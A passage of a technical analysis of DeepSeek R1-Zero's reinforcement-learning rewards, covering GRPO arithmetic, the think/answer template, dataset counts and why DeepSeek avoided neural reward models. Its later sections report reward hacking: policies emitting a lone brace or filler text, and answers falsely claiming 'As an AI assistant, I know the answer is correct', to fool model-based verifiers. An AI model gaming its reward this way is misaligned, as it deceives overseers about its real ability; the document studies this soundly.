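The drawback is that a blind guess can earn the reward. A guess is right 25% of the time with four options and 12.5% of the time with eight. If the policy guesses in all 16 responses to a four-option question, about four will be correct. With four correct, the formula above gives each correct guess an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The chance that at least one of the 16 guesses is correct is 99% with four options and 88% with eight.

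When a mathematics question is far too hard for the policy, all 16 responses will usually be wrong, and the policy learns nothing from them. If the question is multiple choice, some responses will almost always be correct by chance, and training will reinforce whatever reasoning preceded them. Reasoning that has no bearing on the choice should lead to correct and incorrect letters in the usual proportions, so its effects should roughly cancel over many questions. But reinforcing it adds noise to training, and if a question is repeated, the policy may learn the correct letter without learning the chemistry behind it.

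This could have affected R1-Zero only if the model trained on these questions, which the article doesn't make clear. It probably did train on them, since the supplement lists science among the four types of reasoning data, and DeepSeek used science questions in the same kind of training for a smaller model based on Qwen2.5-32B.

### Logic puzzles and program outputs

The 15,000 logic questions averaged about 420 tokens, compared with 161 for the science questions. Some came from the web, including brain teasers, classic puzzles and questions that required specialist knowledge. DeepSeek used these in multiple-choice form so that it could check the answers objectively.

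Software generated the rest. DeepSeek made one kind by converting contest programming problems, along with their test inputs and outputs, into reasoning questions. For example, the policy might have to work out what a program prints if it starts at 1 and keeps doubling until it passes 100. Running the program produces the reference answer, 128, so nobody has to solve the problem by hand.

The other kind consisted of puzzles such as ciphers, probability problems and the Zebra puzzle, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and who owns the zebra. It also included the 24 game, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. A single stored answer isn't enough for this game in its usual form. With 1, 2, 3 and 4, both 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 and (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 are correct, so a checker would have to calculate the result and confirm that the response used each number once.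 Guo and colleagues say that a program could evaluate all the logic problems automatically, but they don't describe the programs. Their table lists only options and numbers as answers, so they may have changed the form of the game.

### How many questions R1-Zero trained on

The published numbers of questions don't add up. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, and Guo and colleagues describe this as 1.6 epochs, where one epoch is a full pass through the training questions. The following is arithmetic from those figures, not something DeepSeek reported:

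**10,400 steps × 32 questions = 332,800 questions drawn**

**332,800 / 1.6 epochs = 208,000 different questions**

The four reasoning rows of the supplement's table add up to only 80,000 questions, or 88,000 if they don't already include the bug fixes. With 80,000 questions, the run would have lasted about 4.2 epochs. Even adding the 66,000 general questions, which R1-Zero didn't use, would lower that only to 2.3 epochs.

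The article defines a training step as one policy update. Each batch of 8,192 responses covered 512 questions and supplied 16 updates, which again gives 32 questions per update, so a different meaning of "step" doesn't solve the problem.

R1-Zero may have had a larger set of questions than the table lists. The article refers to the table when describing R1's first round of reinforcement learning, so the table could cover only the data for that round, and DeepSeek could have removed some questions by then. DeepSeek may also have sampled some types of question more often than others and counted epochs accordingly. The article and the supplement don't include enough information to determine the reason.

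Outsiders can't count the questions because DeepSeek released only samples of them. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives the company 0 for disclosing how it acquired its data, partly because DeepSeek's publications don't fully explain what data it used to turn V3 into R1. That criticism concerns the data's sources rather than the number of questions, but both gaps make the training hard to reproduce. The policy would have attempted each question about 26 times during training if there were 208,000 questions, or about 67 times if there were 80,000, which would have given it more opportunity to memorise the answers.

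### The reasoning before the answer

The accuracy reward depended only on the final answer, even though a response could contain tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. DeepSeek did this deliberately, in keeping with its decision to skip supervised fine-tuning.

An answer that the policy remembered from pretraining earned the same reward of 1 as one it derived carefully. The policy may have remembered some answers, since the mathematics questions came from competitions held before 2023 and V3's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics from the web. DeepSeek removed pretraining text that matched its benchmark questions, but this protects the benchmark results, not the training reward. By contrast, when DeepSeek later used V3 to judge some of the responses for R1's fine-tuning data, it prompted V3 to compare both the reasoning and the conclusion with the reference answer.

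The reward did not depend on how a response reached its answer, so the policy could change how it reasoned. R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout training. Guo and colleagues counted words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. No rule rewarded these words. The most likely explanation is that responses that included checking were correct more often, so training reinforced the checking along with the answers.

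The limit on response length may also have mattered, because a response that reaches the limit before giving an answer has nothing for the checker to match and presumably earns 0. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. R1-Zero almost never used the word "wait" early in training and used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, but its use rose sharply after step 8,000. Because this rise came so close to the change in the limit, it is hard to tell how much of it came from the policy's learning and how much from the higher limit.

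The accuracy reward also did not depend on the language of the reasoning, so it did not discourage R1-Zero from mixing English and Chinese.

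## The think/answer template, the format reward and how the two rewards combined

The prompt template and the format reward both affected how R1-Zero wrote its responses, apart from the final answer. The template was a fixed text that DeepSeek put around every training question.

### The prompt template

A base model may follow a bare question with more questions instead of an answer, so the template makes an answer the natural continuation. It opens by describing a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant solves it. The assistant first thinks about the reasoning "in the mind" and then gives the answer. The reasoning goes inside a pair of "think" tags and the answer inside a pair of "answer" tags, and a short pattern shows the four tags in order. The template ends with the user's question and a label for the assistant's turn, and the policy writes from there.

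For the train question, a response in this format would use the think tags for the working, converting 2 hours 30 minutes to 2.5 hours and dividing 150 by 2.5, then put "60 km/h" between the answer tags.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested how much the template matters. They gave six base models 500 questions from MATH, with and without templates, and had another language model judge whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base tried to answer least often of the six, and R1-Zero's template made it do so more often.

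The same template can also lower a model's score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks with no template and 0.0% with R1-Zero's. Liu and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data included questions joined to their answers, so that it already behaved like a fine-tuned model and an unfamiliar template disrupted it. If reinforcement learning starts from that 0.0%, much of the early improvement only recovers the score lost to the template. The template had the opposite effect on V3-Base, so this criticism applies more to replications that used Qwen models than to R1-Zero. But any base model's starting score, including R1-Zero's 15.6% on the AIME, may partly reflect the template rather than the model's ability.

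### Why DeepSeek constrained only the structure

Guo and colleagues limited the template to structure to see how the model's reasoning would develop by itself. According to the January version of *DeepSeek-R1*, they avoided, for example, requiring the model to reflect or promoting particular problem-solving strategies. This makes sense as experimental design because if the template had told the assistant to double-check its work, an increase in double-checking during training would have been hard to interpret.

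The template isn't completely neutral, though. It asks for reasoning before the answer, so R1-Zero didn't have to learn on its own that writing out the reasoning helps. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" substantially improved results on complex tasks. The template doesn't specify the length, methods or language of the reasoning, or whether it should include checks.

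DeepSeek gave up this restraint when it made R1. The researchers preferred cold-start examples that began by working out what the problem meant, included reflection and verification, and used the first person. As a result, R1 often writes "I", while R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person. Guo and colleagues warn that these vivid patterns mostly reflect "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and don't show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. A passage in which R1 questions itself is therefore weak evidence about what reinforcement learning produces, and a similar passage from R1-Zero is better evidence because DeepSeek hadn't fine-tuned that model on examples of the style.

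### What the format reward checked

The template specifies two pairs of tags, but DeepSeek's descriptions of the format reward mention only the think pair. According to Guo and colleagues, the reward encouraged the model to enclose its reasoning between the opening and closing think tags. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether a response that did this but left out the answer tags would have earned the full format reward or none of it. The supplement adds only that the scoring software included a "format checker" alongside the programs that matched answers and ran code.

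An open-source equivalent gives an idea of how simple such a checker can be. TRL, a training library from Hugging Face, has a format function for use with GRPO, and Mintlify hosts a copy of its documentation. The function returns 1.0 if the response meets three conditions and 0.0 otherwise:

- It starts with the opening think tag.
- It contains exactly one opening think tag.
- It closes the think section before any other content.

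TRL's format reward function does not check for answer tags. A separate function checks correctness and, according to Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, takes the model's responses and a list of solutions. DeepSeek's checker may have been stricter or looser than TRL's.

Rules like these can't distinguish reasoning from filler, so a think section containing only the word "hmm" would pass all three. Training encourages useful reasoning there only because it makes a correct answer, and therefore the accuracy reward, more likely.

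DeepSeek said it used the format reward to make the model's "thought process" explicit and so help with interpretability and later analysis. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the *Nature* paper, doubts that the text is so informative. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, he argues that the tokens in the think section don't correspond to a step-by-step solution, and that it is strange to train a model only on outcomes and then believe it has learned something about the process. His doubts seem justified as far as the format reward is concerned, because it led the policy to label text as reasoning, but no part of the reward tested whether the final answer depended on that text.

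The tags let software treat the two parts of a response differently. When DeepSeek trained R1 on general requests, the reward model for helpfulness scored only the part after the reasoning, while the one for harmlessness scored the whole response. Guo and colleagues note that R1-Zero put only the final answer in the second part, so they had V3 write fuller solutions from R1-Zero's reasoning when they prepared R1's cold-start data.

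### Adding the two rewards

The total reward for a response was a simple sum:

**Reward = accuracy reward + format reward**

Guo and colleagues say that the accuracy and format rewards had "the same weight", although the introduction to their article describes the reward as based only on the correctness of final answers. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, which also depends on the size of each reward. The accuracy reward for mathematics was 1 or 0, but DeepSeek's descriptions don't give the scale of the format reward.

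The examples below assume that the format reward was also 1 or 0, as in TRL. A correct response with tags then scores 2, a wrong response without tags scores 0, and a response that meets only one requirement scores 1.

The table shows four possible groups of 16 responses and the advantage that GRPO would give each response. The last column shows the advantage if accuracy were the only reward. The calculations use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by 16. The papers use only the label "std", which doesn't specify the divisor. Dividing by 15 would make every advantage about 3% smaller.

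| Group | Responses | Reward | Advantage | With accuracy reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 4 correct, tagged | 2 | +1.41 | +1.73 |
| | 8 wrong, tagged | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| | 4 wrong, untagged | 0 | −1.41 | −0.58 |
| All tagged | 4 correct | 2 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| | 12 wrong | 1 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| All wrong | 8 tagged | 1 | +1.00 | 0 |
| | 8 untagged | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Correct only without tags | 4 correct, untagged | 1 | 0 | +1.73 |
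| | 12 wrong, tagged | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |

In the mixed case, the rewards add up to 16, so the mean is 1. Eight of the responses are one point away from the mean and the other eight are on it, which gives a variance of 8/16 = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The first eight are therefore 1/0.71 = 1.41 standard deviations from the mean. The wrong but tagged responses score the mean, so training doesn't discourage them, whereas it would with the accuracy reward alone. The format reward has this effect while some responses still lack tags.

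When every response in a group uses the tags, the format reward raises every score by 1. The mean also rises by 1 and the spread doesn't change, so the format reward cancels out. Once the policy uses the tags reliably, training continues as it would with the accuracy reward alone.

When every response in the group is wrong, the policy would learn nothing from the accuracy reward alone. With the format reward added, it still learns, but only about tags, because some responses have them and others don't. A tagged response that is one slip away from the solution gets the same +1 as tagged nonsense. On an easy question where all 16 responses are correct but half lack tags, the correct responses without tags get −1.

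If the four correct responses in a group of 16 lack the required tags and the 12 wrong ones have them, all 16 score 1, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This assumes the checker can find an answer without tags, for instance in a box. If it looked only between answer tags, and the correct responses lacked those too, they would score 0 and get an advantage of −1.73, while each wrong response would get +0.58, so training would discourage the only correct responses in the group.

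This problem may not last. Once the policy writes a response that is both correct and tagged, that response scores 2, higher than all the others. A strong base model will probably write one before long, but a weaker one may rarely do so. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that format rules may hinder exploration in base models that struggle with the format.

### How much the unknown scale matters

The effect of the format reward's scale depends on the group. If the format reward were worth 0.1 instead of 1, the correct responses in the mixed group would get +1.72, the wrong tagged ones −0.50 and the wrong untagged ones −0.72. These figures are close to those for the accuracy reward alone, so a small format reward would hardly interfere with learning to solve problems.

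In the all-wrong group, however, the advantages would still be exactly +1 and −1. The rewards would be 0.1 and 0, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation removes the scale. However small the format reward is, it has its full effect when all the responses in a group get the same accuracy reward. If all 16 responses are wrong and only one lacks tags, that response gets an advantage of −3.87 whether the format reward is worth 1 or 0.1.

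Liu and colleagues criticise this division by the standard deviation more generally, because it gives more weight to questions on which nearly all responses earn the same reward, usually the very easy and very hard ones. They recommend removing it. Without it, a format reward of 0.1 would have a tenth of the effect of a reward of 1 in every group.

A small format reward seems safer with GRPO because it teaches the model to use the tags when all sampled answers to a question get the same accuracy reward, and otherwise interferes little with the accuracy reward. Nothing in DeepSeek's account suggests that the researchers tuned the format reward for this purpose.

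DeepSeek didn't publish the share of responses with correct tags over time, so it is also unclear how long the format reward kept affecting R1-Zero. The template shows the tag pattern, and copying it is much easier than solving competition problems. The policy probably learned the tags early, and most groups in the 10,400 steps probably resembled the all-tagged group. If so, the format reward played a small part in R1-Zero's later improvement. DeepSeek kept the format reward for R1, and in R1's second round of reinforcement learning added it to the reward models' scores for general requests.

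### The training run

| Setting | Value for R1-Zero |
|---|---|
| Responses per question | 16 |
| Questions per step | 32 |
| Training steps | 10,400 |
| Maximum response length | 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then 65,536 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 |
| KL coefficient | 0.001 |
| Hardware | 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs for about 198 hours |

At a sampling temperature of 1, the software picked tokens according to the policy's own probabilities. A lower temperature would have favoured the most likely tokens and made the 16 responses more alike, leaving GRPO less to compare. The KL coefficient, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, was 0.001. With that value and a new reference model every 400 steps, the penalty left the policy a lot of freedom to change.

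Clipping may have been just as loose. Guo and colleagues don't give R1-Zero's clip ratio, but R1's first round of reinforcement learning used most of the same settings and had a clip ratio of 10. At that value, clipping limits increases in a response's probability only after it reaches 11 times what it was when the model generated the response. Guo and colleagues say that a lower ratio could cut off the learning signal for many tokens and a higher one could make training unstable.

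The run took 101,000 GPU hours. Guo and colleagues estimate that this cost $202,000, assuming an H800 rents for $2 an hour. The estimate doesn't include the cost of pretraining V3-Base.

### The AIME curve

R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek normally calculates this kind of score by sampling 64 answers to each problem and averaging the share that are correct, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. Human competitors averaged 37.8%, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2%.

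The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave a lower final score, 71.0%, but the same majority-vote score, 86.7%. The *Nature* article doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure may have come from an earlier stage of training, since accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised the length limit at step 8,200, but this is a guess.

Guo and colleagues attribute that jump to the higher limit. According to the supplement, DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens in its benchmark tests. If the same cap applied to the AIME curve, the jump can't be explained by test answers having more room, and training with the higher limit must have made the policy better at problems that it could finish within the old one.

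Some of the AIME gain could also have come from memorised answers. The 2024 competition took place before V3-Base's knowledge cutoff in July 2024, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek's method of removing test questions from the pretraining data misses paraphrases. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad, which took place after the cutoff, compared with 43.2% for V3. Memorised answers can't explain that gap, so most of the improvement on competition mathematics is probably real.

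### Why the responses grew longer

R1-Zero's responses grew longer even though no part of the reward depended on length or reflection. Under the assumptions above, a correct response with the required tags scored 2 whether it had 300 tokens or 30,000.

One plausible reason is that longer reasoning solved more problems, but Liu and colleagues found a second possible cause in GRPO itself.

One version of GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Suppose two wrong responses, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000, both have an advantage of −0.58. Each token in the longer response is then penalised a tenth as much. Training therefore discourages short wrong responses more strongly than long ones, and the policy's wrong responses tend to get longer. Among correct responses, training favours the shorter ones.

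To test this, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH questions, using R1-Zero's template and a reward that depended only on the final answer. One run used GRPO and the other used Dr. GRPO, a corrected version that divides by neither the length nor the standard deviation. Responses grew longer in both runs as the reward rose, but with GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off. This later growth was much smaller with Dr. GRPO, and wrong answers on the test benchmarks were considerably shorter. Some lengthening therefore seems to accompany real improvement, and some comes from how GRPO weights tokens.

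It isn't certain that R1-Zero's training had this bias, which depends on DeepSeek's training code. The formula in the *Nature* article treats each response as a unit and doesn't show division by length, while the formula that Liu and colleagues criticise does. Using GRPO instead of PPO may also have affected response length. PPO usually subtracts a small KL penalty from the reward at every token, so the total penalty tends to grow with the length of the response. Guo and colleagues suggest that this can stop responses from getting longer, whereas GRPO applies its KL penalty separately from the reward.

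The reflection in R1-Zero's responses didn't come entirely from reinforcement learning either. When Liu and colleagues ran V3-Base on MATH questions with R1-Zero's template, its responses already included words such as "Aha" and "wait". One response, to a problem about Pascal's triangle, contained "awkward silence" between asterisks, followed by a remark about overthinking and a fresh start. Reinforcement learning made such reflection more common in R1-Zero's responses to the same questions.

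But Liu and colleagues also found that R1-Zero's reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate than those without reflection. This weakens the explanation that checking became common only because it led to correct answers. Some checking may have spread because GRPO reinforces all the steps in a correct response, including those that didn't help.

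## Why DeepSeek used no neural reward model, and how good its evidence was

DeepSeek gave two reasons for not using a neural reward model to train R1-Zero: the policy might learn to hack it, and retraining it to prevent this would take more computing power and complicate the training pipeline. Both reasons are plausible, but DeepSeek published little evidence for either.

DeepSeek's claims about reward hacking also vary in strength. In the January 2025 paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers wrote that they had found a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning. In the *Nature* article, Guo and colleagues based the decision not to use one on "our observation" that such models are susceptible to hacking. The later wording sounds firmer, but the researchers had already presented the claim as a finding in January, and they added no experiment on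 reasoning tasks to support it in the article.

DeepSeek makes its strongest claim only about process reward models. According to both the January paper and the *Nature* supplement, introducing one "inevitably leads to reward hacking". A single long training run with a process reward model that wasn't hacked would disprove this, though not the weaker claim that hacking "may" occur. To support "inevitably", DeepSeek's researchers cite OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) but no experiment of their own.

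### The objections to process reward models

DeepSeek's researchers list process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts from the early development of R1. They give three objections:

1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
3. The policy will hack the process model, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the pipeline.

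The first two problems probably get worse as the policy learns to correct itself. Suppose the model answers the train question by converting 2 hours 30 minutes to 2.3 hours, then corrects the mistake several lines later and starts again. The conversion is wrong but doesn't affect the final answer. *Math-Shepherd*, an earlier project in which DeepSeek's researchers labelled steps automatically, counted a step as good if another model could still reach the correct answer from it. A model that routinely corrects its own mistakes can recover from almost any step, so almost every step would be labelled good and the labels would contain little information.

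The researchers found process reward models useful for ranking several finished responses and for guiding a search. But in their experiments, the benefits during large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the extra computation. They published no figures for this claim, which is weaker than the claim that process reward models inevitably lead to reward hacking. They cautioned that their failures don't prove that process reward models can't work.

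DeepSeek also abandoned Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many partial solutions and uses a learned value model to estimate which are worth extending. DeepSeek wanted to improve the policy and the value model in turns, as Google DeepMind had done with AlphaGo for the board game Go. But text offers far more possible continuations than a board game does, and the researchers found it hard to train a value model accurate enough to keep improving the policy, which is a different problem from reward hacking.

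### Why optimisation breaks a learned scorer

Reward hacking is difficult to measure because researchers need to know how good the responses really are, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth.

The gold model marked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a policy on a proxy's scores and tracked the proxy and gold scores during training. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

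They describe the gold score with a formula based on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, then

**R(d) = d(α − β log d)**

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A larger α means a faster gain at the start, and a larger β means that the proxy's errors cancel the gain sooner. Setting the slope of the curve to zero gives the best place to stop:

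**α − β − β log d = 0, so d\* = e^(α/β − 1)**

The gain at that point is β times d\*. It falls to zero at e^(α/β), which is 2.72 times as far out. The table below shows the curve for α = 1 and β = 0.5, values chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

| Distance d | KL divergence (d²) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
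| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

At a distance of 10, the policy is worse than it was before training. In the experiments, the proxy's score eventually grew roughly in proportion to *d*, so a developer watching only the training reward would have seen it rise steadily.

The rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails near *d* = 0, where it gives an infinitely steep slope. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in *d* fitted those results about as well.

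Part of the explanation is ordinary selection. If a proxy's score is the true quality of a response plus some random error, training favours both good responses and responses with lucky errors. When quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any increase in the score comes from better quality.

Random error of this kind would slow the improvement but wouldn't reverse it. Gao and colleagues point out that the gold score would then always rise with the proxy score. Since it fell, the errors must have behaved differently, or something else must also have gone wrong. A likely cause is that the proxy learned from the initial policy's responses and became less reliable as the trained policy wrote responses unlike them. For example, a reward model might learn that careful derivations tend to be correct. This helps it score ordinary responses, but helps much less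 once training has pushed responses towards looking careful.

Larger proxies and more training data both delayed the fall in the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no higher than without the penalty, so the effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

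These experiments support a narrower claim than "inevitably" implies, namely that a fixed, imperfect reward model becomes dangerous if training continues for long enough. The policy improved before it got worse, and a developer who stopped near the peak would have kept the improvement. The proxies also learned general preferences, not the correctness of mathematical steps, and none of them was a process model.

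### How far a reward model can guide a long run

R1-Zero's training was long, and its loose KL penalty did little to keep the policy near its starting point. With a fixed reward model, training could easily have continued past the point where the policy's true performance peaked.

Collecting more data for the reward model would have been an inefficient solution, according to later work. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain followed roughly this rule:

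**gain ∝ √min(log M, K)**

M is the number of comparisons, and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, moving the policy further brings no more real improvement and risks making it worse. Because the limit grows with the logarithm of M, doubling it requires squaring the number of comparisons. For a reward model trained on 66,000 comparisons, that would mean about 4.4 billion. (This is a simplification, since the full theory also allows for comparisons that have no bearing on a given prompt.)

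Retraining the reward model is a way around this limit. Aouad and colleagues assume that the comparisons are fixed in advance, without any information about which responses are good. But a developer who retrains can collect new comparisons from the policy's latest responses, where the old reward model is most likely to be wrong. DeepSeek did this in *DeepSeekMath*, and it helped. So the case against a neural reward model for R1-Zero depends a good deal on how expensive and awkward repeated retraining would have been.

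### The hacking curve DeepSeek published

DeepSeek has published one chart of reward hacking, for the helpfulness reward model used to train R1, not R1-Zero. Over about 700 training steps, the reward rises while the policy's performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, falls. The performance axis runs from 0.28 to 0.36, so performance fell by at most eight percentage points.

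DeepSeek had taken some care with this reward model. For its training data, the researchers had V3 compare each pair of responses four times, randomly assigning the order of the two. They kept only the pairs with a clear winner and made sure that preferred and rejected responses were about the same length across the whole dataset, since reward models easily learn to favour longer responses. This left 66,000 pairs. The reward model had the same architecture as R1, with an added component that produced a score.

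None of the prompts in those pairs was a reasoning question. The reward model had learned which of two general answers V3 preferred, but it had not been trained to recognise a correct program. A reward model for mathematics or code would learn from correct and incorrect solutions, as DeepSeek's earlier ones had. It might be harder to exploit on those tasks, but the chart provides no evidence on whether it would be.

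The chart may not show reward hacking. For a helpfulness model, the best evidence of hacking would be a rising reward alongside falling human ratings of helpfulness, but Codeforces measures programming ability. A policy could become more helpful in everyday conversation and still get worse at programming, because training on one kind of task can weaken performance on another. Human ratings from the same run would help to tell these explanations apart, but the supplement's account of the experiment doesn't include any.

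DeepSeek acted on this result. R1's second round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and the researchers used general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400 because, they explain, more steps with this reward may lead to hacking. Over the whole round, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, the test of everyday requests, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. A limited amount of training on a learned reward therefore didn't prevent R1 from improving at programming, which fits the rise before the fall in Gao and colleagues' curve. However, DeepSeek still used rules to score the reasoning tasks in this round, which probably explains most of the improvement in code.

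### The comparison DeepSeek didn't publish

Researchers could test DeepSeek's concern about reward hacking directly by training two copies of V3-Base on the same questions for the same number of steps. One copy would get its reward from a checker and the other from a neural reward model, and the researchers would measure both copies' accuracy at regular intervals. If the second copy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, that would be good evidence of reward hacking on reasoning tasks. If its accuracy also kept rising, DeepSeek's main reason for not using a neural reward model would look much weaker.

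DeepSeek has published no comparison of R1-Zero with the same model trained using a neural reward model. A second full-size run would have been expensive, but the researchers could have used a smaller model. To prepare for R1-Zero, they experimented on a model of about 30 billion parameters, and they trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps to compare it with a model fine-tuned on R1's responses. They may well have tried neural rewards at this scale too, since they mention "our experiments" when they discuss process reward models. Without the results, outsiders can't tell how long any such runs lasted, how accurate the reward models were or how badly training went wrong.

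DeepSeek's June 2024 comparison on code had favoured a learned reward over raw test results. That comparison was too limited to show that the later decision against a neural reward model was wrong, but DeepSeek's published experiments provided more evidence for using one on verifiable tasks than against it.

### What a reward model would have cost

The second reason, cost and complexity, is also hard to check because DeepSeek hasn't published the cost of retraining a reward model. Guo and colleagues report a total of 147,000 H800 GPU hours for R1-Zero and R1, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU hour. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, training R1 took 41,000, and producing R1's fine-tuning data took 5,000. The breakdown has no separate figure for training reward models.

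The published settings allow a rough estimate of the compute needed to retrain a reward model. R1's helpfulness model trained once on 66,000 pairs, or 132,000 responses. R1-Zero's policy wrote about 40 times as many, 5.3 million, and generating a response takes longer than processing an existing one. A single retraining would therefore have added little to the run's compute. If DeepSeek had retrained the reward model whenever it replaced the reference model, it would have done so 25 times, on a total of 3.3 million responses. That would have added substantially to the compute, though probably still less than the run itself used.

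New labels for mathematics and code would have been easy to produce because a checker could grade the policy's latest responses automatically. But a checker good enough to label the data can also supply the reward directly. The reward model is worth training only if it corrects some of the checker's mistakes or gives useful scores to individual steps.

A reward model also uses computing resources between retrainings, because it has to process every response, and one with R1's architecture has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek's training software loads the reward model into GPU memory to score the responses, then moves it out to make room for the next phase. The rule-based software is slow but needs no GPU memory. Guo and colleagues publish no timings for either kind of scoring, so it isn't clear which would have been faster overall.

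The added complexity may have been a better reason than the extra resources needed. When a checker's rules stay fixed, a rising accuracy reward is fairly easy to interpret. If a reward model is retrained during the run, its scores before and after may not be comparable, and a jump in the reward could come from the policy, the reward model or both. The researchers would need a separate measure of accuracy to tell which, and on verifiable tasks that would probably be a checker.

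### An independent test of checkers and verifiers

The best outside evidence on this question is a comparison by Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) of rule-based checkers with model-based verifiers (language models that are given the reference answer). In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, they first tested how accurately each kind grades a fixed set of responses, then used both in reinforcement learning.

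For the first test, they took 1,000 questions from each of four open mathematics datasets and had several models answer them. They used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to label which responses matched the reference answers. Two human annotators checked 200 of these labels and agreed with nearly all of them. The researchers then ran three widely used open-source checkers on the responses of a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output.

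More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers recognised only 86% of the correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on one of the harder datasets. They also tended to miss more correct answers from stronger models. Missing correct answers is a real weakness, but this pattern of errors helps to explain why checkers are hard to hack. A policy can hack the reward only by getting wrong answers accepted, and these checkers accepted very few.

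For the second test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with GRPO. In one run, a checker alone supplied the reward. In the others, a model-based verifier rechecked every answer the checker had rejected. The table gives each run's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks. Before training, the base model scored 39.8%.

| Source of reward | Best average score | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
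| Checker alone | 55.1% | None found |
| Checker, then an off-the-shelf verifier | 58.3% | None found |
| Checker, then the same verifier after fine-tuning | 58.1% | After about 450 iterations |

The off-the-shelf verifier was a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and no training specific to the task. Adding it improved the result by 3.2 points when a checker graded the benchmarks and by 2.0 points when GPT-4o graded them. This is good evidence that a neural network can improve the reward, at least when a checker runs first and the network has the reference answer.

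The researchers then fine-tuned the verifier to make it more accurate. Among the answers that the checker had rejected, the verifier now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its acceptances became more reliable too. In reinforcement learning, the reward suddenly jumped after about 450 iterations, but GPT-4o's assessment of the policy's responses didn't. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of meaningless text, and the verifier accepted these as correct. Accuracy on the benchmarks fell, and training eventually collapsed. The table doesn't show this because it gives each run's best score, which the policy reached before the collapse.

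Huang and colleagues also tried 13 kinds of deceptive answer on several verifiers. One kind opened with a sentence such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct." The fine-tuned verifier accepted 35.0% of these, compared with 21.7% before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 77.9% of the wrong answers that came with a false claim of having checked the work. But xVerify, a family of verifiers that give a verdict without writing out reasoning, accepted about 1% or fewer in each of the main categories of attack. So some neural verifiers resist known tricks well. Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the policy can find new tricks throughout training.

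These results support DeepSeek's worry about hacking, but not the idea that a neural scorer always fails. They also show that a developer can't choose a verifier by its accuracy on a fixed set of responses, since the fine-tuned verifier was more accurate and failed anyway. The experiments used a small policy and small verifiers, and R1-Zero trained for far more than 450 iterations. A larger verifier might have resisted hacking for longer, while a run as long as R1-Zero's might have exposed flaws in the off-the-shelf verifier too.

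### Judging against a reference answer

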